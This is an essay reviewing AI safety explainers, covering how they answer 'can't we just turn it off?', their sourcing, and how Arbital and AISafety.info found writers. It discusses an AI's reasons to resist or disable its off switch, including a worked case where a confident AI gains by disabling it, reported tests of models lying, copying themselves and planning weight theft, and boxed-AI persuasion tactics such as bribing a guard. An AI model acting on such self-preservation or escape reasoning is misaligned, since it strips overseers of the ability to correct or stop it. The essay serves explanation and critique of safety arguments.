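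Utility indifference is an attempt to balance the two exactly. The AI's goal includes a correction, so that it expects to do equally well whether or not anyone presses the button. According to a commenter on Arbital's corrigibility page, it is more accurate to say that the AI behaves as if it were certain the button wouldn't do anything, so it neither protects nor removes the button.

The LessWrong post *stop buttons and causal graphs* describes an AI of this kind. It ignores a hand moving towards the button and switches off when it sees somebody press it. It makes no serious effort to press the button itself, but it wouldn't avoid standing on a button left on the floor. The poster asked whether this solved the problem. A commenter linked to an earlier post that discussed this solution and its problems, and the poster replied that they had come up with it independently. An entry on the off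 switch could save people from reinventing the idea by including one sentence about indifference and a link.

Another approach is to make the AI unsure what people want and have it learn their goals from what they do. This is called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. Miles covered it in a second video five months after the first, and TheTVDB's episode listing, *Stop Button Solution?* (2020), calls the approach "a promising solution".

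Suppose an AI thinks there is a 60% chance that people want what it is about to do. They gain 10 points if they do want it and lose 10 if they don't. If the AI goes ahead, they gain 2 points on average. If it leaves the off switch with someone who knows what people want, they gain 6 on average, because that person stops the AI only when people don't want the action. An AI that cares about what people want therefore has a reason to keep its off switch.

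The difficulty comes when the AI is nearly sure. If it is 99% confident and the person at the switch makes the wrong decision one time in fifty, going ahead is worth 9.8 points and leaving the switch alone is worth about 9.7, so the AI does slightly better by disabling the switch. Arbital has a page on roughly this problem under the name "fully updated deference".

Arbital's corrigibility page raises the related objection that uncertainty helps only if the right answer is among the ones the AI considers. In its example, an agent wants to make people happy and has narrowed down what this means to two possibilities, one involving an opiate and the other a stimulant. If people resist the opiates, the agent learns from that and gives them stimulants. It still won't let anyone turn it off, because its designers never included the possibility that people don't want it to drug them at all.

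### Does the argument need reinforcement learning?

One reader of the *Superintelligence FAQ* doubted that the goal of curing cancer could lead a machine to destroy humanity. Modern systems represent the meaning of a phrase as a point in a space with many dimensions, and the reader expected "cure cancer" to be far from "nuke humanity" in that space. Designers could then reduce the reward sharply as an action got further from the goal.

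The commenter was replying to this reader when they said that the old warnings assumed pure reinforcement learning. To show how bad people had expected things to be, they asked the reader to imagine training an AI to cure cancer entirely from human ratings of its behaviour, without letting it learn language first. They were thankful that pure reinforcement learning wasn't popular, and suspected this was because anyone who tries it struggles to get anything useful from it.

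The first reader's suggestion doesn't quite answer Alexander's argument, since his superintelligence understands what people mean but has a different goal. The comment about reinforcement learning is a better criticism because it concerns the goal. If you train a system from scratch on a single score, you are in effect asking for something like "as many digits as possible". A system that first learns from a lot of human writing may pick up many of the counterbalancing considerations that Alexander says his program lacks. In terms of the table, it may value the second trillion digits much less than the first, or may treat seizing somebody else's computer as a serious drawback.

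Developers now do a lot of reinforcement learning after the language stage, and the commenter warned that the resulting behaviour can still generalise badly. Someone could also accept the whole criticism of the takeover argument and still worry about the off-switch, because a system with an unfinished task has some reason to avoid shutdown even if it isn't trying to maximise anything. The question is whether its other considerations outweigh that reason.

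Even for pure reinforcement learning, Alexander's "No" was a little too quick. A system that learns from rewards could learn to avoid interruptions if they reduced its reward. The World Economic Forum's *What if robots decide they want to take control?* (2016) describes research on this problem from the same year as the FAQ. The researchers claimed to have a framework in which a human operator could repeatedly interrupt an AI without the AI learning to prevent or cause the interruptions. That deals with learned resistance, but it doesn't obviously help with a system that works out, before anyone has ever interrupted it, that a shutdown would be bad for its goal.

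Anthony Aguirre writes in *Couldn’t we just turn AGI off* that, in the right circumstances, today's systems have consistently shown behaviour such as lying, copying themselves and trying to stay on. If Anyone Builds It claims that companies have seen models plan to steal their own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and that the companies have found reasons to dismiss each incident. Both sites argue against building such systems, and neither claim shows how often a model would resist an ordinary shutdown outside a test.

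A writer can also use arguments that don't depend on the AI's motives. The point in *If Anyone Builds It* about companies and their revenue would hold even if the AI had no preference about being on. So would Aguirre's comparison with social media and the internet, which nobody can simply turn off any more. These arguments are less striking than the example of a program that resists shutdown to keep computing digits of pi, but they need fewer assumptions.

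### Laying out the answer

Newcomers need different amounts of this detail, so each resource has some way to give a short answer first and put the rest underneath.

Alexander nests his questions by number. Question 2.1.2.1, on whether he is just following an exponential trend line off a cliff, comes under 2.1.2, on why progress might be very fast. Readers with that doubt find it answered immediately, and others can skip to the next main question. Everything is on one page, so readers don't get lost. The disadvantage is that later answers, such as 5.1, depend on earlier ones.

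Arbital's writers handled the problem with separate pages, some of which had lists of prerequisites. They could also write short summaries that appear when a reader hovers over a link. According to *Arbital has been imported to LessWrong*, LessWrong kept the summaries working but imported the prerequisites and reading paths as read-only. Writers there can't add prerequisites to new pages.

They can add a lens, though users disagree about what lenses are for. One thought a lens was one person's opinionated view of a subject, while another remembered lenses as versions for different readers, such as machine learning programmers or the general public. The second use would suit the off-switch objection well. A commenter on Arbital's corrigibility page suggested leading with the intuition about self-doubt because they found it more interesting than the shutdown button.

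Alexander does something like this in a later post, *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference*. He explains that programmers who know they won't get everything right the first time want to make the AI humble. If it decides that it should cover the universe in paperclips, it asks people first and changes its plan when they object. A beginner who read that before the formal definition would know what the definition is meant to capture.

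AISafety.info divides the material into small entries that open on the same page. Below the off-switch answer, readers can open related questions on instrumental convergence, corrigibility, and why we can't build an AI that shuts itself off after some time. Another related question, "Aren't there some pretty easy ways to eliminate these potential problems?", is also the heading of Part 5 of the FAQ. Unfamiliar terms have a dotted underline and show a definition on hover.

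Commenters on *Stampy's AI Safety Info soft launch* found problems with both features. One pointed out that closing an answer didn't close the ones opened from it, so the page grew cluttered and it was impossible to tell which question had led to which. This commenter could imagine wanting to read everything under an interesting subtopic, but the design put them off. A team member agreed it was confusing and said they had been planning to change it.

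The reader who had asked "Capable of what?" also disliked the hover definitions. "AGI" appeared several times in some paragraphs, underlined each time, and this reader preferred a definition only at the first use. The team member thought this sounded reasonable, but noted that people might then meet an unexplained term without realising that an earlier use had a definition.

That reader had a more serious complaint about the introduction. It claimed that AI systems might soon reach superhuman skill, and the reader asked how. A sentence later it moved on to human extinction, and the reader thought this would lose anyone who didn't understand the fundamentals. The team member acknowledged the trade-off. Justifying every claim makes the text too long, but keeping it short means leaving gaps or covering less.

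A commenter on the *Superintelligence FAQ*, by contrast, complained that Stampy seemed "pretty shallow, even more so than this FAQ". On the off switch, AISafety.info's entry and Alexander's 5.1 are almost the same length, so length can't explain the difference. But anyone who reads the FAQ in order has already read several thousand words on fast progress, containment and literal goals before 5.1. AISafety.info's writers have to assume that a reader has come straight from a search engine, so they spend about a hundred words on the human analogy, and most of the support is in other entries that the reader may never open.

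Length doesn't guarantee support either. One viewer on Boing Boing still called Miles's 20-minute video "a bunch of trivial cases and ad hoc scenarios", while another asked for a summary because they didn't have time to watch. The commenter who found Stampy shallow thought the FAQ skipped a step because it hardly discusses agency. They had just read the argument, in a longer introduction, that intelligence alone doesn't make a system an agent and that something in its training has to select for agency. Alexander treats his pi program as an agent from the first sentence of the example, so a reader with this doubt won't find it answered in any of the nested questions.

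The AISafety.info entry partly answers that doubt, but only in the footnote that limits the problem to powerful, goal-directed systems and arguably exempts some language models. This is probably the most useful sentence in the entry for someone whose only experience of AI is a chatbot that stops when they close the window. Moving it to the main text would add one line.

### A checklist for judging an answer

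Editors can use these questions to check whether a draft entry is ready. The examples come from the off-switch objection, but most of the questions apply to any recurring objection.

- **Which question does it answer?** "Can't we just turn it off?" may mean that the machine wouldn't mind, that it couldn't stop us, or that people would obviously press the button. An answer to one of these may leave the reader with another.
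- **Can you list the premises?** Write them down and look for each one in the text. In short answers, the machine's ability to resist is the one most likely to be missing.
- **What happens if you change one?** If the conclusion depends on an open-ended goal, readers should learn that from the entry before they learn it from a critic.
- **Does the writer separate a reason from a prediction?** A program that would get more digits by resisting has a reason to resist. Whether it does so also depends on its chances and on what else it cares about.
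- **What will the reader suggest next?** For the off switch, it will probably be a rule, a reward for obeying or a hidden button. The entry should answer at least the likeliest of these and link to the others.
- **Does it include the best proposed solution?** A reader who later hears about uncertain goals or utility indifference from someone else may conclude that the writer was hiding them.
- **Can someone follow it without clicking on anything?** Give it to a person who has read nothing on the subject and ask them to explain it back. An editor who knows what "instrumental" means won't notice that it needs explaining.
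- **Where are the qualifications?** If one of them would change a typical reader's mind about whether the argument applies to the AI they use, it belongs in the main text.

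## Tracing the answers to their sources

An answer can meet every item on that checklist and still get a fact wrong. In the *Superintelligence FAQ*, Alexander writes of "Facebook's Andrew Ng", but in 2016 Ng worked at Baidu, the Chinese search company. He also says that DeepMind's Go program, AlphaGo, beat the human champion in April in one answer and in March, the correct month, in another. Neither error affects his argument, but some of his other facts matter more, and readers should be able to trace those to their sources.

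To trace an answer to its source, readers need a link at the claim itself, because a reading list at the bottom doesn't show which item supports which sentence. The link should lead to the work that first made the argument or took the measurement, since each retelling can introduce mistakes. That work has to agree with the claim, and the wording should make clear whether readers are looking at a measurement, an argument or an opinion.

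Alexander's readers can't always tell a thought experiment from a claim backed by evidence. One reader doubted that an AI told to cure cancer would "nuke humanity" and asked whether the idea was "valid and backed by evidence". The cancer example is a thought experiment, but Alexander doesn't label it "deliberately extreme", as he does his example about the digits of pi.

### Four claims in the *Superintelligence FAQ*

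In reply to people who think it is too early to worry, Alexander cites a survey of leading AI scientists, which he says shows that "on average they expect human-level AI as early as 2040", with AI above human level shortly after. He doesn't name the survey in the text, but it is almost certainly the one Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom ran in 2012 and 2013, since the 2040 date matches and Bostrom reports the results in the book Alexander was adapting.

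Müller and Bostrom asked for the year by which there would be a 50% chance of a machine that could do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. The median answer among all 170 respondents was 2040. But the respondents came from four groups, the largest being 72 people who had attended conferences on AGI. The phrase "leading AI scientists" best fits a different group, the hundred most cited authors in the field. Twenty-nine of them replied, and their median was 2050. "On average" is also slightly inaccurate, because the mean for the whole sample was decades later than the median.

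"Shortly after" is even less precise. The median respondent gave superintelligence a 10% chance of arriving within two years of human-level AI and a 75% chance within thirty. Alexander's reply still holds, since 2050 is also soon enough to worry about. But a sceptic who looked up the survey would find that seven in ten of the most cited researchers hadn't answered, and that those who had put human-level AI ten years later than his sentence suggests. With a few more words, he could have written that 170 researchers gave 2040 as the median year by which human-level AI was as likely as not.

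Alexander cites Steve Omohundro for the claim that very different goals lead to the same subgoals, but doesn't name the work. A footnote in AISafety.info's *What is instrumental convergence?* gives the title as "The Basic AI Drives" (2008). In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, the philosopher David Thorstad traces the idea to the same paper and to a 2012 paper by Bostrom.

Alexander's version is close to Omohundro's but stronger. Omohundro does argue that advanced systems will tend to protect themselves and preserve their goals. But Alexander's word is "power", while Omohundro writes about acquiring resources and using them efficiently. The difference matters in an argument about takeover because a system could gather a lot of computers without gaining any power over people. Omohundro also describes his drives as tendencies that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted". Alexander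 attaches a similar condition to his pi example but omits it when he presents Omohundro's claim.

Alexander also treats the claim as more certain as the FAQ goes on. In question 5.1, he writes that Omohundro "argues" that such systems will share a few subgoals. In 5.2, he calls two of them "Omohundro goals" and concludes that a weak AI will act friendly whether it is or not. He is now using a debatable argument as a premise, and Omohundro's name makes it sound like an established result.

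Alexander's *Superintelligence FAQ* compares AlphaGo's hardware with TaihuLight, then the world's fastest supercomputer, and explains a petaflop as a trillion operations per second, when it is actually a quadrillion. One commenter asked whether "peta-" meant quadrillion. Another agreed that it did and suggested writing 10 to the power of 15, because some readers take "trillion" to mean 10 to the power of 12 and others 10 to the power of 18. LessWrong's copy of the FAQ still had the error in 2024.

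This mistake makes both computers a thousand times slower than they were, but it doesn't affect the ratio between them, which is all that Alexander uses. He divides TaihuLight's speed of almost 100 petaflops by AlphaGo's 0.5 and gets two hundred. The 0.5 is therefore the number to check, and none of the commenters asked about it. If AlphaGo had used a whole petaflop, the ratio would be a hundred, and the program that calculates pi would need a 1.1% chance of seizing the supercomputer, instead of 0.55%, before it was worth trying. That hardly changes the conclusion, but an editor with limited time for fact-checking should start with the numbers that the argument uses.

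The remaining claim is in an editor's note about GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. The editor wrote that GPT-4 "scores better than 89% of humans on the SAT, LSAT and the Bar Exam", the American tests for entering university, law school and the legal profession. The claim is based on OpenAI's own technical report, where GPT-4 placed at about the 89th percentile on the maths half of the SAT, the 93rd on the reading and writing half, the 88th on the LSAT and the 90th on the bar exam. 89% is a fair summary of those scores, but it understates how GPT-4 compares with humans in general, because the percentiles only cover people who took each test, and most humans would do much worse on a bar exam than people who have been to law school.

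A bigger problem with the bar exam figure is the group GPT-4 was compared with. Eric Martínez, in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance* (2024), argued that the 90th percentile came from a comparison with people who sat the exam in Illinois in February. Many of them had failed in July and were trying again, so the group scored lower than usual. Comparing the same GPT-4 scores with a July group, Martínez put them below the 69th percentile overall and at about the 48th on the essays. Among people who had passed, he estimated that they would be at about the 48th percentile overall and the 15th on the essays.

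Adding "OpenAI reports that" to the sentence would have fixed most of this. The sentence would then have been true before and after the re-analysis, and readers would have known that the company had measured its own product.

### An audit of four entries

A text copy of Alexander's original post can't establish whether the post linked to any of these works, because copies often lose their links. For example, a text copy of AISafety.info's entry on the off switch has nothing under the heading "Further reading", but in the entry's Google Doc, the same heading has a link to a 2017 research paper, *The Off-Switch Game*.

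The audit below therefore counts links only for the off-switch entry, whose Google Doc preserves them. For the other three, it counts claims that name a source in their wording, since a text copy preserves that. It includes only claims about how the world is or was, not definitions, imaginary cases, predictions or steps of reasoning.

| Entry | Claims | Linked to a primary work | Linked to a secondary page | Attributed by name only | No source |
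|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISafety.info, off switch | 6 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| AISafety.info, instrumental convergence | 4 | Not counted | Not counted | 3 | 1 |
| AISafety.info, AI in a box | 4 | Not counted | Not counted | 0 | 4 |
| Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis* | 8 | Not counted | Not counted | 2 | 6 |

In the lower three rows, "no source" means only that the text doesn't name one, and some of those claims may have links on the live pages. The four entries are also a very small sample, and not a random one. The Arbital count covers the entry from its start to the end of its discussion of moral internalism. That portion is several times as long as the three AISafety.info entries combined, but it comes from a single entry on a large site. The Google Doc lists its links separately from the words they belong to, so the audit matched them to claims by subject. Somebody else would probably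 split a few of the claims differently. Anyone repeating the audit for Arbital with the links included could start from *Arbital scrape v2*, a LessWrong post that offers a plain copy of the old site with the links between pages intact.

The best-sourced claim in the off-switch entry is that nobody yet knows how to make even a simple goal-directed AI corrigible. It seems to link to Arbital's page on the shutdown problem, which is close to where the problem was first written up. The statement that people have been working hard on this seems to link to MIRI's home page, so a reader would have to search for the work itself. AI researcher Stuart Russell's line that you can't fetch coffee if you're dead links to Wikipedia. The entry gives no source for its claims that people resist being killed, that a calculator is perfectly corrigible, and that some language models arguably are, though only the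 last really needs one.

The entry on instrumental convergence is better sourced. It cites Omohundro's paper, and credits Bostrom with a list of five subgoals and Russell, again, with the coffee line. The footnote on Omohundro gives an author, a title and a year, so a reader could find the paper even if a link stopped working. For Bostrom the entry gives only a surname, and a newcomer won't know whether to look in the book or the 2012 paper. The only claim without a source is that agents can be destroyed, goals can change and resources are limited, which nobody is likely to dispute.

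The text of the entry on keeping an AI in a box names no sources. Most readers will accept without a source that people escape from prison and that secure software is hard to write. But they may want one for the claim that ends the entry: "Experimentally, humans have convinced other humans to let them out of the box. Spooky."

The experiments were role-playing games. According to LessWrong's *AI Boxing*, Yudkowsky and Justin Corwin each pretended to be a superintelligence and tried to persuade someone playing a guard to let them out. Yudkowsky played five games against people who had approached him, and the guards had to listen for at least two hours. Corwin played 26 games, with no time limit, against people he had approached. Both persuaded the guard in many games, but not all.

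The transcripts of Yudkowsky's games aren't public, so outsiders can't tell what persuaded the guards. An older version of the page on LessWrong lists some tactics a boxed AI might try, such as offering its guard enormous wealth, or predicting a disaster and then claiming that it could have prevented it.

The games support the modest claim that some people will agree to open the box after a long conversation with a clever human, at least when nothing real is at stake. That is a decent reply to someone who is sure they would never give in. But the word "experimentally" makes readers expect a measurement with a method they can look up. A sentence about who played whom would have let them judge the evidence for themselves.

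Arbital's entry has two attributions, both to the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume. It quotes a long passage from his *A Treatise of Human Nature* without naming the book. It presents its arguments "in rough order of when they were first historically proposed", but gives no dates and names no one except Hume. It also mentions that "some philosophers" answered Hume by building reasonable goals into the definition of intelligence, and describes what most modern philosophers seem to mean by moral internalism, but a student who wanted to read any of these philosophers would have nothing to search for.

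### When the author is the source

Most of the Arbital entry doesn't appear in the count because it consists of reasoning. In one example, Gandhi is offered a pill that would make him want to kill people, and he refuses it because he doesn't want anyone murdered. An AI that wants paperclips would refuse a new goal for the same reason, like the stamp collector on Arbital's corrigibility page. No earlier measurement supports this argument, and readers can only check it by thinking it through.

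They can do that quite well without a source. In another of the entry's arguments, the writers suppose that it takes a million bits to describe a mind, which gives 2 to the power of 1,000,000 possible minds. Just one mind with a given goal would make "some mind has this goal" true and "no mind has this goal" false. The writers admit that the argument would work for any property of a mind. A reader might add that the number of possible minds doesn't help if the property is impossible, just as none of the infinitely many triangles has four sides. The argument therefore makes the orthogonality thesis plausible, but it needs support from the entry's other arguments.

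LessWrong's *Instrumental convergence*, which came from Arbital, also begins with an imaginary case, in which you land on a distant planet and find giant metal pipes crossed by superconducting cables. You don't know what the structure is for, but you guess somebody built it for a purpose. Here too, readers must decide for themselves how far the comparison with an AI holds.

For some ideas, the Arbital page is the primary source. LessWrong's guide to the imported pages describes "Goodhart's Curse" as a neologism and "executable philosophy" as Yudkowsky's own term. An entry elsewhere that links to one of these pages is citing the original source, even though the page looks like a wiki article and has no references.

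Terms also change, which makes older work harder to find. The guide notes that people would now call the subject of one Arbital page "misgeneralization", so someone who searched for that word might miss the page. Omohundro's "drives" are now mostly called "instrumental convergence".

An entry on the orthogonality thesis can cite the right author and still get the claim wrong. Stuart Armstrong's *General Purpose Intelligence* credits Bostrom's "The Superintelligent Will" with formalising the thesis that an artificial agent's final goals and its intelligence are independent, but Armstrong defends a narrower version. Arbital distinguishes a weak form, that some possible mind pursues a given goal, from a strong form, that such a mind needn't be twisted or inefficient in any way. An entry that stated the strong form and cited Armstrong would send readers to a paper that may defend less than the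 entry claims. AISafety.info's *What is the orthogonality thesis?* at least reminds readers that the thesis is only about what is possible.

Wiki pages add a practical difficulty because their text can change after somebody cites them. An academic reference partly solves this. The reading list in EA Forum's *Instrumental convergence thesis* gives an access date for Wikipedia's article and the journal, volume and page numbers for Bostrom's 2012 paper. But the entry's references are all at the end, so readers still can't tell which of them supports which claim.

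### Rules for citing

AISafety.info doesn't seem to have a public citation guide for its human-written entries. *Stampy's AI Safety Info soft launch* refers new writers to a "Get Involved" guide on Coda, which may well include some citation advice. The write-a-thon guide had no step specifically for checking a claim against the linked source. The site's chatbot, however, is supposed to cite sources for its answers, according to AISafety.info.

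The Effective Altruism Forum's wiki has a citation policy that would suit volunteers. In a comment under the EA Forum's *Style guide*, somebody who worked on the wiki explained that contributors don't have to format their citations, as long as they give enough detail for a contractor to do it. This is sensible because only the writer knows which paper they had in mind, but someone else can easily do the formatting.

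AISafety.info could use an equally light rule. Writers who report a measurement or someone's view would paste the supporting sentence from the source into a comment in the Google Doc, along with a link. A reviewer could then compare the two sentences in about a minute. This would probably have caught the boxing claim, because the writer would have looked for an experiment and found a description of a game instead. Readers can already comment on the documents, so they could report any bad sources that reviewers missed.

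### Whether the entries cite critics

Alexander names far more supporters than critics. In question 1.1 alone, he quotes DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg, Stephen Hawking, Bill Gates, Elon Musk and Stuart Russell, and describes Bostrom's work. Ng is the only living critic he names, and he quotes Ng's remark about Mars to answer it. The three AISafety.info entries in the audit mention Omohundro, Bostrom and Russell, but no critics.

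Arbital covers opposing views in much more detail. It considers someone who believes that any mind that understands what is right must want to do it, and lists six ways this person could respond to the idea of a brilliant paperclip maximiser, one of which is to reject the orthogonality thesis. But it names almost none of the opponents. For instance, it describes "inevitablist theses" without naming anyone who holds one. AISafety.info's *Why can't we just use Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics?* likewise says that "rules of this kind are sometimes proposed" without identifying who proposes them.

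Newcomers raise many of these objections in conversation, and there is no paper to cite. But when a critic has published the objection, the answer should include the name. A writer can easily weaken an objection without meaning to, and without the name readers can't look up the original to check.

The entry on instrumental convergence would benefit most from citing a named critic. It moves from the claim that agents with many different goals would share some subgoals to the claim that a goal-directed AI "would by default want to seize control of the world". The pi program calculation already shows that an AI can have a use for more computers without a takeover being worth attempting. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, challenges roughly this step from shared subgoals to takeover. He argues that the case for existential risk from power-seeking AI needs a strong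 version of the instrumental convergence thesis, and that none of the leading defences establishes one.

Thorstad's objections would be relevant to the site even though its editors might say that they aim to represent AI safety researchers and that he is an outside critic of the field's main argument. Several researchers have tried to prove formally that AI systems would tend to seek power. Thorstad lists papers from 2015 to 2023, and his own paper is about how much those theorems prove. An entry could mention both the theorems and his objections in two sentences, which would tell readers that the argument is still in dispute.

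### Does an introduction need sources?

People recommend the *Superintelligence FAQ* because it is short and pleasant to read. One commenter called it their "go-to" for explaining the basics "in a reasonable number of words". The same person later wished for a more up-to-date version, but said they liked it largely for Alexander's prose, which they would feel awkward copying. If Alexander had stopped to discuss the four groups in Müller and Bostrom's survey, some of these readers would have given up.

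This is a good defence of the arguments. Anyone can redo the sums in the pi example or decide whether Gandhi would take the pill, and citing a philosophy paper wouldn't make either more convincing. A citation might even mislead readers, as the label "Omohundro goals" does by making an argument look like a discovery.

That defence is much weaker for the survey. Readers can't work out what 170 researchers answered just by thinking, and Alexander uses the survey because he wants evidence from outside his own reasoning. Sources don't have to interrupt the text, either. A link adds no words, and the footnote on Omohundro is at the bottom of the page, where only people who want it will look.

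So an introduction needs sources only for surveys, test scores, experiments and any views it attributes to other people. By that standard, only six of the audit's fourteen unsourced claims need one. Two of these are the claim that some language models are corrigible and one about the boxing games. The other four are in the Arbital entry: the order in which people first proposed the arguments, two statements about what philosophers think, and a technical claim that one theoretical AI design can care only about its own sensory data.

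## Finding and paying the writers

Sourcing those six claims would probably take one careful person an afternoon. Finding that person is harder, and finding enough such people to write and maintain several hundred entries is harder still. Arbital relied mostly on volunteers and attracted too few. AISafety.info paid some of its writers and published a few hundred answers before money ran short.

### Arbital from 2015 to 2017

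The main account of Arbital's early years is Andreev's *Arbital postmortem* (2018). Yudkowsky suggested the project to him in the summer of 2014. Andreev looked into earlier attempts to build software to map knowledge, found "a huge graveyard" of them, and said no. In January 2015, tired of looking for a better start-up idea, he changed his mind. He thought that at worst he would make a tool useful only to Yudkowsky.

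Yudkowsky designed the site and Andreev wrote all the code. They planned to solve five problems roughly in order: explanations, debate, notifications, ratings for pages, and ratings for users (karma). At the end of 2015 they opened a private version to MIRI, but many months passed before anyone there besides Yudkowsky used it.

They most wanted to explain AI safety, but they reasoned that if the site covered only that, and Yudkowsky had written most of it, the public wouldn't use it much or accept its claims. So in 2016, after Eric Rogstad and Stephanie Zolayvar joined, the team switched to intuitive explanations of mathematics. People were enthusiastic about the idea, but it took Andreev some time to realise that they all wanted to read such explanations and almost none of them would write any.

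The team invited writers, hosted a writing party and ran a group chat. Yudkowsky wrote a guide to Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability given new evidence, and Soares wrote a guide to logarithms. At its height, Arbital had about a dozen regular writers, who produced a few pages a week, and between 50 and 200 readers a day. Most readers came through a redirect from Yudkowsky's older guide to Bayes' theorem, so probably few came for the regular writers' pages.

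In August 2016 the company raised $300,000 from about nine investors, most of whom invested because of Yudkowsky. Around the same time, the other three decided things weren't going well and took over the design from him. They gave up on explanations and built a debate site where users could attach a probability to a claim. Early in 2017 Andreev burned out and spent a month playing video games. He returned convinced that people who wanted better debates online wouldn't put in the work to get them either. Rogstad and Zolayvar wanted to continue with the debate site and eventually left. Andreev spent the rest of the year on what he calls "Tumblr for mathematicians", burned out again, and gave up.

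### What went wrong

Andreev gives several causes, most of which involve the shortage of writers. Arbital had too few readers to attract writers and too few good pages to attract readers. Nobody on the team had experience recruiting people or liked doing it much. He now thinks they should have persuaded established bloggers to move to Arbital and bring their audiences.

Andreev also built the product around one user, Yudkowsky, and often joked that they would end up with a website only one person in the world could use. Building for one user can work if that user relies on the product heavily and resembles later users. But Yudkowsky asked for features that nobody used, himself included, and very few people write explanations as long and complex as his.

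The team also built features before it had readers. It spent a long time on a system that would choose a sequence of pages based on what each reader already knew, but had about thirty pages to test it on. The question-and-answer feature got hardly any questions because the site had so few users.

Commenters under the postmortem added other causes. One, who had worked in start-ups, couldn't find a business plan in it. Andreev answered that the founders had planned to make a lot of money, but that there were too many steps between what they were building and any income. The same commenter thought the founders could have tested their main assumptions with little work. They could have asked people to write something for free before there was a product. They could also have coded one of Yudkowsky's explanations by hand as an ordinary web page, which might have taken a week, to see whether Arbital's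 pages were better to read.

Another commenter's version of the first test would have asked people whether they *would* write. That might well have misled the team. One person the team approached in 2016 said they would think about it, later admitted feeling mild pressure to sound enthusiastic, and never wrote more than a few small edits. A founder who wants to know whether volunteers will write should ask each of them for one page and count how many deliver it.

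Yudkowsky seems to be the commenter who disagreed with this whole diagnosis. He replied that his design included rewards for writers, that the team ran out of time before building them, and that he had never expected the versions they built to attract many users. Two people asked him what the rewards were. He may be right that his full design never had a fair trial, but the team twice assumed that people would contribute without those rewards, first with mathematics and then with debates, and was wrong both times.

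The switch away from AI safety deserves more suspicion than it got at the time. Yudkowsky was already writing alignment pages, and one commenter rated them above Bostrom's *Superintelligence* for giving people a concrete understanding of the subject. But another commenter searched LessWrong for links to Arbital and found none outside the LessWrong wiki, though a third pointed to one in their own post. Someone estimated that Yudkowsky would have had ten to a hundred times as many readers if he had shared the best pages on Facebook once a month, and guessed that he was waiting until the product was finished. So the team went looking for people to write about mathematics when it already had good pages on alignment and had barely told the people most likely to read them. Andreev wrote in 2018 that AI safety had become more respectable, and that if he tried again he would return to the original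 plan of building a site to explain it.

### A question from a real person

The person who only made small edits explained why in a long comment. They found it "too easy and addictive" to answer questions on Math StackExchange, a site where users answer each other's mathematical questions and vote on the answers. When you solve someone's problem there, you soon get upvotes or a thank-you. You don't have to choose a subject, and you can aim the explanation at whatever seems to confuse the person who asked.

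An Arbital page seemed to offer none of this. It reminded the commenter of a Wikipedia article, where you choose the topic yourself, don't know whom you are helping, and get no credit.

Arbital's sequences of linked pages made things worse. If the commenter wrote only some of the pages, readers would first need to understand other people's pages, which might be bad or take an approach the commenter disliked. If they wrote the whole sequence, they would have to keep track of everything a reader had learned so far while guessing where imagined readers would get stuck. They would have felt differently about being asked to explain logarithms to specific people, one at a time.

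This is only one person's account, but it suggests that a question-and-answer site should show writers who asked each question and what that person already understood. It also suggests making each answer stand alone, so that no writer's work depends on a stranger's, and sending the finished answer to the person who asked, because otherwise the writer will never hear whether it helped.

AISafety.info's entries are short and mostly separate, and anyone can request a new one through the search box. But volunteers don't know who made the request, and that person may never come back. The project's forum threads are closer to StackExchange, since the asker is there to reply. Volunteers might do better to answer someone in a thread first, then turn the reply into an entry.

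Writers can also get a free review by announcing their work. In *Stampy's AI Safety Info*, markov (2023) listed the project's new answers for July 2023, including one by Jannes Elstner on theorems about whether AI systems would tend to seek power. An unusually careful reader, who had studied two of the three papers behind the answer, objected to its definition of power and argued that because the theorems covered a whole range of possible agents, they supported weaker conclusions about any single one. Elstner defended his definition by quoting one of the papers. After several long comments, they found that they mostly agreed apart from terminology, and the reader offered to add a caveat to the answer.

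Wikipedia is the obvious counterexample, since its writers get no questions and little public credit. In a comment on Andreev's postmortem, a founding member of Wikipedia's Czech branch said that a dedicated community wrote most of the encyclopedia. According to the commenter, feedback, the company of other committed people, a share of power, and even some of the arguments keep its members going from day to day. The commenter saw almost no thought about such things at Arbital. Andreev broadly agreed, but said that Eric Bruylant, a colleague with experience in the Wikipedia community, had worked on them part time. A dozen regulars are probably too few for that kind of community anyway, because each has hardly anyone to outrank.

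### One author, volunteers or paid editors

The *Superintelligence FAQ* needed one author and no new software. Alexander chose the questions, wrote in his own voice and posted the result, so he never had to fit his answers to another writer's or wait for a reviewer. This is clearly the cheapest way to produce a short introduction, but few projects have a writer like Alexander. Andreev found that guides as good as those by Yudkowsky and Soares took a great deal of time, and that few people were both able to write them and free to do it unpaid. He also couldn't tell whether readers loved the Bayes guide because of Arbital's format or because Yudkowsky had written it.

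Arbital's team also depended on one gifted person, Yudkowsky. The developers often had to wait for him because they couldn't predict what he would want next and he wasn't in the office every day. A project that relies on one author should probably let that author work alone.

Volunteers can cover far more questions, but they need a reason to join and stay. AISafety.info offered them a way into the field. The announcement *Join AISafety.info's Writing and Editing Hackathon (Aug 25-28)* described the work as "legitimate peripheral participation", meaning newcomers can do something useful without a big commitment. They didn't need much technical knowledge, and they could earn more responsibility, starting with suggested edits and working up to permission to edit any document.

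The project's writing events, which also brought in new questions, had small cash prizes. *Announcing AISafety.info's Write-a-thon* offered $1,000, $600, $300 and $100 for the four best entries at the June 2023 event, and $200 for a serious entry picked at random. *Join AISafety.info's Distillation Hackathon (Oct 6-9th)* (2023) kept the amounts but offered the first four prizes to the best contributors, with edits to other people's articles also counting, and the $200 to whoever helped the others most. This was a sensible change, because a prize for the best entry encourages people to polish only their own article, and the project also needed them to improve other people's.

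The best argument for paying editors is that volunteers who came to learn about a new subject may not want to overhaul a two-year-old answer, and no asker will thank them for doing it.

### The distillation fellowships

AISafety.info ran two rounds of paid fellowships in 2023. For the first, *AI Safety Info Distillation Fellowship* offered up to five people $2,500 a month to edit full-time for three months, working with each other and with Miles. The second round ran from 3 July to 2 October at the same rate, with at least five places and probably some part-time ones.

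Applicants had to work on the site before they were chosen. In the first round they wrote and edited as volunteers until 6 March, and the organisers judged them on the quality of their work, the feedback they gave others, and any ideas they had for developing the project. In the second round, the June event was the main test, and applicants ranked the people they would most like to work with. This is a good way to choose editors, since an interview can't show whether somebody gives useful comments. The site also got some unpaid work from people who didn't get a place.

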